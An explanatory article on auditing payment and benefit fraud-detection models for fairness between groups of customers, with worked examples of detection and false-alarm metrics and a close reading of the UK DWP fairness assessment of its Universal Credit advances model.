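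*Control traffic*, from the payment company Adyen, describes the same method and calls it standard practice in the industry. Adyen never releases payments of €2,000 or more, payments it has already refused several times in a row, or payments from high-risk countries. These exclusions are a sensible way to limit losses, but they could leave some groups' declines out of a fairness audit. The sample could miss many declines of immigrants who often pay from a high-risk country, and of honest customers whom the model repeatedly stops. An auditor should report what share of each group's declines had no chance of release, and give only a range for how many of those were fraudulent.

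Random checks have benefits beyond audits. Britain's benefits department uses a random control sample of claims to check its model. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers investigate some claims at random, because those who investigate only the most suspicious ones can learn the wrong patterns of fraud. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulates random audits of both approvals and declines. With too few audits, a bank takes longer to gather enough evidence to trust automatic decisions, but too many add to its staff's workload. Deng also proves that late labels can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how quickly fraud changes.

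In *Virtual Control Group*, written at Meta, Tocker (2022) notes that regulation or product constraints often prevent companies from releasing payments they believe are fraudulent, and that manual labelling is very noisy. Tocker instead matches each blocked payment to approved ones with a similar predicted risk, and uses their outcomes to estimate how many blocked payments were fraudulent. On public card data, the best version of this method was off by about 3 percentage points on average. But in simulations where the risk model had the wrong form, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

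Matching has a more serious problem if the bank declines every payment above a score threshold. No approved payments then have equally high scores, so the auditor has to assume that slightly less suspicious payments are a good guide to the declined ones. Estimated labels can also distort comparisons between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated fraud rate equals its decline rate multiplied by the average labelling error among its declines. Suppose the estimates overstate fraud among declined payments by 10 percentage points in both groups. Group B's measured fraud rate then rises by 0.072 percentage points and Group A's by only 0.036, because the model declines Group B's payments at twice the rate.

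### Finding out who belongs to which group

Banks usually know a customer's age and address, but seldom their race. Payment processors often know less because they see only the card. Kamalaruban and colleagues cite privacy and regulation as the main obstacles to obtaining this data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, except for mortgages, even though the law forbids them to discriminate by race.

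The easiest way to group customers is by an attribute already in the data. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), for example, compares card customers by continent. Grouping by continent is reasonable if the concern is about foreign customers, but it can't replace a comparison by race or sex.

The usual way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

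$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) = \frac{P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})}{\sum_{\text{all races}} P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})}.$$

Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname are black and 60% are white. Suppose also that one in 5,000 black Americans lives in the customer's neighbourhood, compared with one in 20,000 white Americans. The formula gives a 73% chance that the customer is black. It assumes that, within each race, surname and location are unrelated, which isn't quite true because relatives often live near each other.

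The auditor can either assign each customer to a group when the probability passes some cutoff, or count the customer partly in each group. Both methods can bias the result. Xin and colleagues show that each inferred group is a mixture of real groups, which tends to shrink the measured differences between them. Suppose 80% of the genuine payments labelled Group B really come from Group B, and 97% of those labelled Group A really come from Group A. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured FPRs are 0.54% for Group B and 0.31% for Group A, instead of the true 0.60% and 0.30%, so the gap shrinks by nearly a quarter.

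Often the errors are related, however, and then the gap can grow instead. According to Xin and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen et al., 2019) found that the bias depends partly on how race and location correlate with income, and that the result is very sensitive to the choice of cutoff. BISG is most confident about people in segregated neighbourhoods. If a fraud model declines more payments in poor areas, and the customers whom BISG labels as black live mostly in poor, segregated ones, the audit will overstate the racial gap. This is a real danger because fraud models commonly use location. Xin and colleagues compared inferred race with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance premiums, and found that inferred race could make disparities look either smaller or larger.

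Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, reports no significant differences between BISG groups in how much each input influenced the model's scores. But a model can rely on the same inputs for everyone and still decline far more honest customers in one group, so an auditor with inferred groups must compare outcomes.

Where the law allows it, asking customers directly avoids the guesswork, but many won't answer. If those who answer have had the same experiences as those who don't, the only harm is a smaller sample. But customers whose cards the bank has just declined may be less willing to respond. If 20% of such customers in Group B respond, compared with 30% of the others in the group, the group's measured FPR falls from 0.60% to about 0.40%. The bank can partly check for this because it has payment records for everybody.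 If people who didn't answer had more declines than people who did, the survey is probably missing some of the harm. Customers with missing names or addresses need the same check, since BISG can't classify them. Even a small survey can also show how often BISG gets race wrong among the bank's own customers.

### Payments, cards or people

The auditor also has to decide whether to count payments or customers. Most audits count payments, which gives more weight to people who use their cards more. For example, in a group of 100 honest customers, ten might make 1,000 payments each and have 0.2% of them declined, while the other 90 make 20 payments each and have 1% declined. The FPR across all payments would be 0.32%, but the average customer's FPR would be 0.92%. Counting payments could therefore make a group with many occasional card users look better served than most of its members are.

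Kamalaruban and colleagues assume in their audit that each account belongs to one person, but point out that several people may share an account or have cards on it. If a husband and wife share an account, the account holder's sex doesn't show which of them made a purchase. Counting by card helps when each card has a named user. Otherwise, it is better to put shared accounts in a separate category than to guess who used them.

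Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend evaluating cardholders as well as payments, for instance over each person's last 100 transactions. They admit that deciding how to weight these transactions is hard. A fixed number of transactions might cover a month for one customer and three years for another, during which the bank may have replaced the model. A fixed period avoids this problem but leaves little data on people who rarely use their cards.

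An auditor should calculate uncertainty by customer, even when the metrics count payments. One thief may use a stolen card ten times in an hour, and the model will probably treat all ten attempts alike, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate thefts. The auditor can allow for this by bootstrapping customers, which means repeatedly drawing customers at random with replacement, keeping each customer's payments together, and recalculating the metrics to see how much they vary.

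## Measuring equal protection against fraud

Once payments are labeled and customers are grouped, an auditor can measure how well the model protects each group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of frauds the model catches, the value detection rate (VDR) is the share of fraudulent money it catches, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of approved payments that are legitimate. A model can therefore perform equally across groups on one metric and very unequally on another.

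### The share of frauds stopped

In the invented example, TPR is 60% in both groups, so the parity gap is zero and a theft from someone in Group B is as likely to fail as one from someone in Group A.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also found nearly equal TPRs for men and women in two synthetic card datasets. They trained each model ten times, set a single threshold for everyone that gave five false alarms per fraud caught, and averaged the results. The TPR gap stayed below 0.05, their cutoff for significant bias, even after normalisation. The gaps were larger when they set separate, stricter thresholds for each sex.

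Equal TPR doesn't mean that customers are equally safe. The model misses 4 frauds per 10,000 payments in Group A and 8 per 10,000 in Group B, because criminals attack Group B twice as often. In general,

$$\text{missed frauds per payment} = p\,(1-\text{TPR}),$$

where *p* is the fraud rate. To bring Group B down to 4 per 10,000, the model would have to catch 80% of the frauds against it. Unless the model catches everything, two groups with different fraud rates can't have both the same TPR and the same rate of missed fraud.

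TPR is a better test of the model than the rate of missed fraud, because the model affects which attacks succeed but has much less influence on how many there are. In the European figures, remote card payments have more than 20 times the fraud rate of payments made in person, so a group that shops mostly online will suffer more attacks whichever model the bank uses. The rate of missed fraud is the better test of the bank's protection as a whole, because customers lose money to the frauds that get through, and a bank can reduce attacks in other ways, for instance by requiring 3DS authentication more often.

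Surveys suggest that exposure to fraud differs between groups. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics found that women and disabled people had higher odds of being fraud victims, after adjusting for other characteristics. People in households with incomes below £10,400 had lower odds than those in households with £52,000 or more.

American data point the other way. In *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?* (2025), Routh and Toh, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, report that 22% of financially vulnerable credit card holders experienced card fraud in 2023, compared with about 17% of other cardholders. They classed anyone who couldn't pay a $400 emergency expense with cash or its equivalent as financially vulnerable. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a household can have a decent income and no savings,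 but they show that an auditor shouldn't guess which group criminals target most.

These surveys can't replace the bank's own data, because they don't separate how often a group is attacked from how well the model detects those attacks. If the bank quietly blocks a stolen card, its owner may never learn of the attack and so won't report it. If the model misses a larger share of the attacks on one group, that group could report as much fraud as another that is attacked more often.

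TPR also ignores the order and size of thefts. Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023) note in *Value Detection Rate* that a fraudster may try several small payments on a compromised account before a large one. Suppose a thief makes three test payments of £1 and then one of £900, and the model stops only the last. TPR is 25%, although the model saved nearly all the money. If the model had instead stopped the three tests and missed the £900 payment, TPR would be 75%.

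Even when frauds are counted accurately, some doubt remains about a gap in TPR. Differences in how often customers report fraud can create or hide a gap, Group B's TPR is based on only 400 frauds, and a real gap may have causes other than bias.

### The share of money saved

VDR gives each fraud a weight equal to its amount. Dervovic and colleagues, who work at JP Morgan, describe it as a standard measure in the industry that academic papers had neglected. For a group *g*, their estimate becomes

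$$\text{VDR}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} f_i\, r_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i \in g} r_i\, y_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the amount of payment *i*, $y_i$ is 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model flags it and 0 otherwise. If every amount were £1, the formula would give TPR.

Suppose that frauds against Group A are worth £100,000 and the model stops £70,000 of that, while frauds against Group B are worth £60,000 and the model stops £27,000.

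| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 60% |
| VDR | 70% | 45% |
| Average fraud | £100 | £150 |
| Average fraud caught | £117 | £113 |
| Average fraud missed | £75 | £206 |
| Money lost per 10,000 payments | £300 | £1,650 |

The model catches the same share of frauds in both groups, but in Group A it tends to catch the large ones and in Group B it tends to miss them. The two metrics are linked by

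$$\text{VDR} = \text{TPR} \times \frac{\text{average fraud caught}}{\text{average fraud}},$$

so VDR is above TPR when the model does better on large frauds and below it when the model does better on small ones. Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend computing both for this reason. A small TPR gap with a large VDR gap means that the unequal protection is concentrated in expensive fraud.

The last row of the table shows that Group B loses 5.5 times as much money per payment as Group A, a gap that an audit of TPR alone could overlook. This ratio is the product of three factors. Group B's fraud rate is twice as high, its average fraud is 1.5 times as large, and the model lets through 55% of the money in its fraudulent payments instead of 30%, which is 1.8 times as much. Only the last factor measures how well the model detects fraud, and TPR doesn't reveal it.

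VDR's weakness is that a few large cases can dominate it. If a thief made one more payment of £10,000 on a card in Group B, VDR would rise to 53% if the model stopped it and fall to 39% if it didn't. TPR would stay at 60% either way. The same payment would matter less in Group A, where VDR would be 73% or 64%, because more money was stolen from that group. Small groups therefore tend to have the least stable VDRs.

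Fraud losses are usually very uneven. The Office for National Statistics found that among victims who lost money in England and Wales, 70% lost less than £250 and 1% lost £10,000 or more. Losses from authorised fraud are even more uneven. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) capped compulsory refunds for these scams at £85,000 per claim. The regulator expected the cap to cover 99.8% of cases in full but about 90% of the money, which implies that the largest 0.2% of cases accounted for at least about a tenth of all losses.

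Dervovic and colleagues prove that measured VDR approaches its true value as the number of payments grows, and their tests on two public datasets support this. But the proof assumes that payments are independent, which is false when a thief uses one card repeatedly, and a small group may have too few frauds for the estimate to get close to the true value. As a simple check, an auditor can recalculate VDR with every fraud capped at, say, £1,000. If the gap between groups disappears, a few large thefts caused it, and the auditor can look at those individually.

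### Whose money it is

VDR also counts every pound equally, whoever loses it. Routh and Toh estimate that 29% of American consumers were financially vulnerable in 2023. A $500 loss may cause them financial distress, while people with ample savings may manage a $2,500 loss without difficulty.

Refunds often don't remove this difference. Routh and Toh looked at people's most recent fraud involving something other than a credit card. Among victims of bank account fraud, which includes debit card fraud and scams, 39% of the financially vulnerable had losses they never fully recovered, compared with 20% of those who could cover three months' expenses. The vulnerable victims also spent longer trying to get their money back. Routh and Toh suspect that scams, which American banks usually don't have to refund, make up a larger share of the fraud against vulnerable victims, but they can't confirm this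 from the survey.

An auditor can adapt VDR to account for this by weighting each theft differently, for example by the amount as a share of the customer's balance. Suppose the model stops a theft of £5,000 from a customer with £100,000 and misses a theft of £500 from a customer with £600. Ordinary VDR is 91%. Weighted by share of balance, the first theft counts for 0.05 and the second for 0.83, so VDR falls to 6%.

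This version is also imperfect, because a customer with £600 in one account may have savings at another bank, and any choice of weights involves a judgement about how much worse a loss is for someone poor. It is probably best used alongside ordinary VDR, and mainly for fraud where refunds are slow or uncertain. The customer's balance matters much less for credit card fraud, which the bank normally refunds.

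### Ranking payments by amount

A bank can usually investigate only a limited number of payments. It can save more money by choosing those with the highest fraud score multiplied by amount, instead of those with the highest score. Dervovic and colleagues tested this on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of real online card payments. Ranking by score times amount caught more of the stolen money, whatever share of payments were inspected.

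Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, measured what a bank gives up when it multiplies a model's fraud score by the payment amount. Wu trained a model on the earlier payments in IEEE-CIS, tested it on 118,108 later ones, of which 3.4% were fraudulent, and flagged the 1% with the highest scores. Multiplying by the amount raised the share of stolen money caught, which Wu calls dollar recall, from 18.8% to 38.4%. But the share of flagged money that was fraudulent fell from 89% to 33%, so the genuine payments stopped per $100 of fraud caught rose from about $12 to about $200. Average precision, a measure similar to PR AUC, fell from 0.548 to 0.307.

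A milder version, which multiplied the score by the square root of the amount, kept much of the benefit. It caught 33.5% of the stolen money, with average precision of 0.457. Giving larger frauds more weight during training worked less well. Ordinary class weighting, a common way to handle rare fraud, gives all frauds the same extra weight. When Wu kept the total weight on fraud the same but shifted it towards larger frauds, the model caught 18.0% of the stolen money, no better than the plain model.

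The gain also depends on how much fraud the model already catches. On Sparkov, a synthetic dataset that Kamalaruban and colleagues also used, Wu's plain model caught 99.0% of the stolen money at the same 1% limit. Ranking by score times amount raised this to only 99.5%, while the share of flagged money that was fraudulent fell from 47% to 25%.

Wu didn't compare customer groups, but the ranking rule would affect them differently. A £1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud gets a value of 50, while a £40 payment with a 90% chance gets 36. The bank would check the £1,000 payment first, although it is probably genuine, and might never check the £40 one. Customers who mostly make small payments would get less protection, and customers who often make large ones would get more false alarms.

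In the invented example, this change might help Group B, because the frauds that the model misses there are large. At a bank whose poorer customers suffer mostly small thefts, it would move protection towards richer customers. The poorer group's TPR could fall while the bank's overall VDR rose. The poorer group's own VDR could also rise if a few of its thefts were large. An auditor should therefore compute both metrics for every group before and after such a change.

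### The chance that an approved payment is fraudulent

NPV is close to 100% in both groups, so it helps to set the false omission rate (1 − NPV) beside it.

| | Group A | Group B | Parity gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPV | 99.96% | 99.92% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |
| False omission rate | 0.040% | 0.081% | 0.04 points | 50% |

The two rows contain the same information but give very different impressions. Normalisation makes small gaps in false positive rates visible, but it hardly changes the gap in NPV because it divides by a number close to 1. The false omission rate shows that an approved payment in Group B is twice as likely to be fraudulent.

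Kamalaruban and colleagues found a very low NPV gap in both their datasets and attributed it to the large number of genuine payments. That explanation is right, but it also means that the low gap is weak evidence of fairness. In the invented example, a bank that approved every payment would have NPVs of 99.9% and 99.8% for the two groups, so it would also seem to treat them alike. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) show in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* that this is a general problem. They listed all 553 million ways to divide 56 people in two groups among the possible outcomes. When one outcome was rare, a far larger share of these combinations had exactly equal NPV. Equal TPR also became more common when positive cases were rare, but they consider that problem less severe. They acknowledge that using only 56 people probably exaggerates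 how often exact equality occurs.

Reporting the false omission rate makes the gap visible, but doesn't show where it comes from. Out of *N* payments, the model misses *p*(1 − TPR)*N* frauds and approves (1 − *p*)(1 − FPR)*N* genuine payments, where FPR is the false positive rate. The false omission rate is therefore

$$\text{FOR} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{TPR})}{p\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

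When fraud and false alarms are both rare, the denominator is close to 1, which leaves

$$\text{FOR} \approx p\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

For Group A this gives 0.1% × 40% = 0.040%, and for Group B 0.2% × 40% = 0.080%, almost exactly the true values. The false omission rate is therefore nearly the same as the rate of missed fraud per payment, and it depends on both how often criminals attack a group and how well the model detects the attacks. Here the model misses 40% of fraud in both groups, so the twofold difference comes entirely from the fraud rate.

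Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's TPR, which doctors call sensitivity, as essentially stable, while NPV falls as a disease becomes more common. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives the example of a questionnaire for at-risk drinking. If 10% of a population are at-risk drinkers, 2% of those who screen negative are at-risk drinkers too. With the same questionnaire, that 2% rises to 4% if 20% of the population are at-risk drinkers.

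Making NPV equal can therefore require very unequal detection. The model could equalize NPV by catching 80% of the frauds against Group B, or by catching only 20% of the frauds against Group A. The second option would help nobody in Group B and let another 400 frauds through in Group A. An audit that looked only at NPV parity would rate both equally fair.

Keeping TPR equal rules out both solutions. Groups with different fraud rates can then have equal NPV only if the model clears different shares of their genuine payments (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020, *Fairness Metrics*). In the invented example, if the model's treatment of Group B stayed the same, it would have to decline about half of Group A's genuine payments. No bank would do that, so equal TPR and equal NPV are incompatible in practice here.

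Still, the bank can compute NPV without labels for the payments it declined, which is an important advantage over TPR and VDR. Garg and colleagues suggest considering practical limits such as missing labels when choosing a metric.

A practical first check is the false omission rate, expressed as missed frauds per 10,000 approved payments. If the groups differ, the auditor can estimate how much of the difference comes from the fraud rate and how much from TPR. This requires labels for declined payments, which can come, for example, from releasing a random sample of them.

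### What the protection costs honest customers

All three metrics leave out most of the harm a model does to honest customers. TPR and VDR don't count genuine payments at all. Dervovic and colleagues note that a model that flags every payment has a perfect VDR, and the same is true of TPR. NPV is undefined for such a model because it approves nothing, but otherwise NPV barely responds to false alarms.

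Suppose the model declined another 10,000 genuine payments in Group B. The group's TPR would still be 60%, its VDR 45%, and its NPV would still round to 99.92%, but the chance that the model declines a genuine payment would rise from 0.6% to 5.6%.

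## Measuring equal quality of service

The two service metrics, the false positive rate (FPR) and precision, take into account the false alarms that the protection metrics leave out. In the invented example, only one of them is equal across the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 3,000 / 999,000 = 0.30% | 1,200 / 199,600 = 0.60% | 0.30 points |
| Precision | 600 / 3,600 = 16.7% | 240 / 1,440 = 16.7% | 0 |

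Both results are correct. They differ because Group B's fraud rate is twice as high.

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. It is one in six in both groups, so an investigator has equal reason to suspect a flagged customer from either group. If precision were 30% in Group A and 5% in Group B, an investigator who treated all flags alike would wrongly suspect 70% of flagged customers in Group A and 95% in Group B.

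FPR measures how often the model declines genuine payments. This is usually what matters at a till, because catching more fraud doesn't help a customer whose genuine payment is declined. Precision can improve without any benefit to honest customers. If the model caught all 400 frauds against Group B and still declined the same 1,200 genuine payments, precision would rise to 25%, but FPR would stay at 0.60%.

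FPR is therefore the better main measure of service for card payments. Precision matters more when a flag leads somebody to investigate a customer or close an account. Precision is also easier to compute in that it requires only the flagged cases. FPR requires the number of genuine payments as well, but a bank can approximate this with the total number of payments, since nearly all are genuine.

### What a false positive rate means for a customer

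An FPR of 0.60% sounds negligible, but people pay by card often. If a customer makes *n* genuine payments a year and each has the same independent chance of a false decline, then

$$P(\text{at least one false decline}) = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR})^n.$$

The table shows the result for 100 payments a year, along with the chance of repeated declines.

| In a year of 100 genuine payments | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
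|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of false declines | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Chance of at least one | 26% | 45% | 1.7 |
| Chance of at least two | 3.7% | 12% | 3.3 |
| Chance of at least three | 0.35% | 2.3% | 6.5 |

Nearly half of Group B's customers would have a false decline each year, compared with about a quarter of Group A's. The relative gap is larger for repeated declines, which are probably what makes customers stop relying on a card.

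In practice, false declines aren't independent. A model that flags one of a customer's purchases will probably flag similar ones too. Suppose all the false declines in Group B fell on a tenth of its customers. Those customers would have an FPR of 6% and about six false declines a year each, while everyone else would have none. The group's FPR would still be 0.60%, but only about 10% of its members would have a false decline, instead of 45%. The auditor can see which pattern is closer to the truth by counting how many honest customers in each group had no false declines, one, two, and so on. Several attempts at the same purchase should count as one episode.

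Equal FPRs also don't give every customer the same number of false declines. At an FPR of 0.30%, a customer who makes 20 payments a year has a 6% chance of at least one false decline, and one who makes 500 has a 78% chance. A group that pays for everything by card will have more false declines per person than a group that often uses cash, even if the model treats every payment alike.

This isn't obviously unfair, because people who use their cards more also benefit more from them. But a customer who has no other way to pay may use a card constantly and suffer most when it fails. The auditor should therefore report false declines per customer as well as FPR. If FPRs are equal but false declines per customer aren't, the difference comes from how much people use their cards, not from a lower threshold for one group.

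### Challenges and delays

Some flags lead to a challenge or a delay instead of a decline. Counting every challenge as a decline exaggerates the harm, but ignoring challenges leaves out the customers who fail them.

Suppose the bank in the example replaced all its declines with challenges. It would challenge 3,000 genuine payments in Group A and 1,200 in Group B. Suppose also that 5% of honest customers failed the challenge in Group A and 20% in Group B, perhaps because more customers in Group B had changed phone numbers or were abroad. Then 150 genuine payments would fail in Group A (0.015% of its genuine payments) and 240 in Group B (0.12%). The change would help both groups, but honest customers in Group B would lose a purchase eight times as often as those in Group A, up from twice as often. An auditor should therefore compute the challenge rate for genuine payments and the share of honest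 customers who fail the challenge in each group.

The length of delays matters as well as their number, and the median can hide long waits. Suppose a bank releases all of Group A's held payments after one day, but releases 60% of Group B's after one day and the rest after two weeks. The median delay is one day in both groups, but the average is one day in Group A and more than six in Group B. Comparing the slowest tenth of cases in each group would also reveal the difference.

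### Why overall decline rates mislead

It may be easier to compare how often each group's payments fail for any reason. *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* reports on a survey of 2,108 American adults by PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, in late November and early December 2025. About one in four adults aged roughly 18 to 29 reported a declined payment in the previous month, compared with 15% of all adults. The youngest group was about six times as likely as baby boomers to have had a decline. Their declined payments were also larger, averaging $263, compared with $53 for boomers and older people.

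Many of these declines were unrelated to fraud, including the 27% caused by lack of funds and others caused by credit limits or mistyped PINs. Nearly three in ten respondents said their bank had flagged their last declined retail payment as suspicious, and about as many said the bank considered it unusually large. Because respondents were describing their own purchases, the declines for suspected fraud were presumably false alarms.

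Excluding declines unrelated to fraud could widen or narrow the age gap. Lack of funds explained about 40% of boomers' declines but 18% of the youngest group's, so excluding those declines would widen the gap from about sixfold to about eightfold. But the youngest group was more than twice as likely as boomers to blame a credit limit, and excluding those declines too would narrow the gap again.

The gap between groups can even reverse when only declines for suspected fraud are counted. Suppose a bank declines 3% of younger customers' genuine payments, 2.5% for lack of funds and 0.5% for suspected fraud. It declines 2% of older customers' genuine payments, 1.2% for lack of funds and 0.8% for suspected fraud. Younger customers have a higher overall decline rate, but the fraud model wrongly declines a larger share of older customers' payments.

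The survey also counts people rather than payments, so young people may report more declines partly because they make more purchases. Customers may not know why a payment failed. A bank can measure declines more accurately by using its own records of why each payment was declined and counting only the declines that the fraud model caused, although some of these declines will never get a reliable label.

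In the PYMNTS results, digital wallets, which store card details on a phone or other device, accounted for 31% of declines in November 2025, more than twice their share in February. At every income level, wallet payments had more declines for suspected fraud than physical card payments. PYMNTS notes that this could mean either that wallets attract more fraud or that banks wrongly stop more wallet payments. People who had recently run short of money for living or emergency expenses were the most likely to use wallets. A model that is too strict with wallets could therefore cause more false alarms for poorer customers, even if it doesn't use their income. Computing FPR separately for wallets and cards within each group would help an auditor find this.

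### The UK audit of Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the department has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to look for fraud in requests for advances.

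*Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. If the risk is high, the system refers the request to a caseworker, who approves or declines it. DWP mixes in a random control group of requests and doesn't tell caseworkers the risk rating or that the model made the referral. This should make them less likely to assume that the model is right. Claimants can appeal against a refusal or ask for another advance, and being refused doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

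The department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025. It used two measures:

- The referral rate is the share of requests in a group that the model rated high-risk. The department calls differences in this rate "risking disparity".
- The confirmed share is the share of those referrals that a caseworker then refused. The department calls differences in this share "outcome disparity". It is the model's precision, if caseworkers' decisions are correct.

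The department divided each group's figure by the figure for the largest comparable group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the department calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. If a claimant had made several requests, the department chose one at random.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate ratio | Confirmed share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
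| Ages 25 to 34 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Ages 45 to 54 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Ages 55 to 65 | Ages 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 ratio for non-UK nationals. For claimants aged 66 and over, the ratios were 49.24 and 0.23. The department advises caution with these ratios because the group makes up only 0.1% of the data. People that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual cases, for instance through a younger partner.

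The department considered it a good sign when both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1. People aged 16 to 24 had more referrals than those aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers confirmed a larger share of them, so the department concluded that the model was finding real risk. For people aged 55 to 65, the model made 2.8 times as many referrals per request, but those referrals were correct only 58% as often. The department acknowledged that the model wasn't working as well as expected for claimants over 44.

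### Wrong referrals among honest claimants

The assessment doesn't report how often the model referred honest people, but the published ratios reveal a good deal about it. The number of wrong referrals per request is the referral rate multiplied by the share of referrals that were wrong. Let *R* be the referral rate ratio, *C* the confirmed share ratio and *q* the confirmed share in the comparison group. Then

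$$\text{ratio of wrong referrals per request} = R \times \frac{1 - Cq}{1 - q}.$$

For non-UK nationals, *C* is 0.97, so the fraction is at least 1 whatever the value of *q*. The model therefore made at least 2.27 times as many wrong referrals per request for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, although its precision was nearly the same for both groups. This is the same pattern as in the invented example.

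For other groups, the answer depends more on *q*, which the department didn't publish. The next table shows the result if caseworkers confirmed 20% or 50% of the comparison group's referrals.

| Group | Wrong referrals ratio if *q* = 20% | Wrong referrals ratio if *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Ages 55 to 65 | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.99 | 1.46 |

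The department's test of whether both ratios point the same way can miss harm to honest claimants. Couples passed because the model referred them less often than single people and caseworkers confirmed a smaller share of their referrals. But if caseworkers confirmed more than about 21% of single people's referrals, couples had more wrong referrals per request than single people. The youngest claimants also passed, but they had more wrong referrals than people aged 35 to 44 unless caseworkers confirmed at least 66% of the older group's referrals.

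These calculations treat every refusal as a correct referral, as the department does. But a caseworker might refuse an honest person who can't produce the right document in time. If that happens more often to non-UK nationals, the model's precision for them is lower than the published figures imply, and their share of wrong referrals is higher.

The department warns that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request that appears to come from a 60-year-old may come from someone of a different age. This is a good reason not to conclude that older people commit more fraud. But it doesn't explain the wrong referrals, because honest claimants presumably gave their real age and nationality.

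### What it would take to compute FPR and TPR

The ratio of wrong referrals isn't quite the ratio of FPRs, because its denominator includes fraudulent requests. To compute FPR, the department would need to estimate the number of genuine requests in each group and publish the number of wrong referrals.

Even without those numbers, we can safely conclude that FPR was higher for non-UK nationals. The two FPRs could be equal only if at least 56% of UK nationals' requests were fraudulent. The department estimates fraud and error on advances at no more than £60 million out of £800 million, or 7.5%. If no more than a tenth of UK nationals' requests were fraudulent, the model referred honest non-UK nationals at least twice as often as honest UK nationals.

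The true positive rate (TPR) is harder to estimate because it depends on how much fraud the model missed. The control group could help, since it includes requests that the model rated low-risk. The department reports that high-risk requests were confirmed as fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the control group.

Its description of that group is ambiguous, however. It combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio couldn't exceed 2, even if every low-risk request were genuine, because half of the control group would be as fraudulent as the high-risk requests. The phrase more likely means that the department sampled both kinds at the same rate, so that the control group resembles requests as a whole. In that case,

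$$\text{TPR} = 2.9 \times \text{share of all requests referred}.$$

A model that referred 2% of requests would catch about 6% of the fraud, and one that referred 10% would catch 29%. The register entry omits how often the department uses the model, citing an exemption for information that could help criminals.

To compare TPRs between groups, the department would need a large control group and would have to break down its results by age and nationality. If 1% of low-risk requests in a group were fraudulent, checking 2,000 of them would find about 20 frauds, and the margin of error on the 1% would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. In December 2025 the department's most senior official told MPs that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). It infers the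 level from its wider fraud statistics instead.

The group data are also incomplete. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about their race, sex and other characteristics, but the department uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants respond. Too few of the claimants whom the model rated high-risk did so, so age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could test. It also looked at nationality, couple status and reported illness to help it understand the model, but cautioned that these can't stand in for race, marital status or disability.

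### The department's conclusion

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued in part that a referral has little effect on an honest claimant. The median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and a caseworker approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had stopped. Other fraud controls caused the same delay.

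A day's wait is a fairly small harm, although somebody asking for an advance may need the money for food. The short median is good evidence about the typical referral, but it doesn't show how long the slowest half of cases took, and the department didn't report delays by group. The median also leaves out honest people whom a caseworker wrongly refused, who may have suffered the most.

To reduce the differences by age and nationality, the department also promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. According to the register entry, the department retrains the model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities.

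### Critics and later reviews

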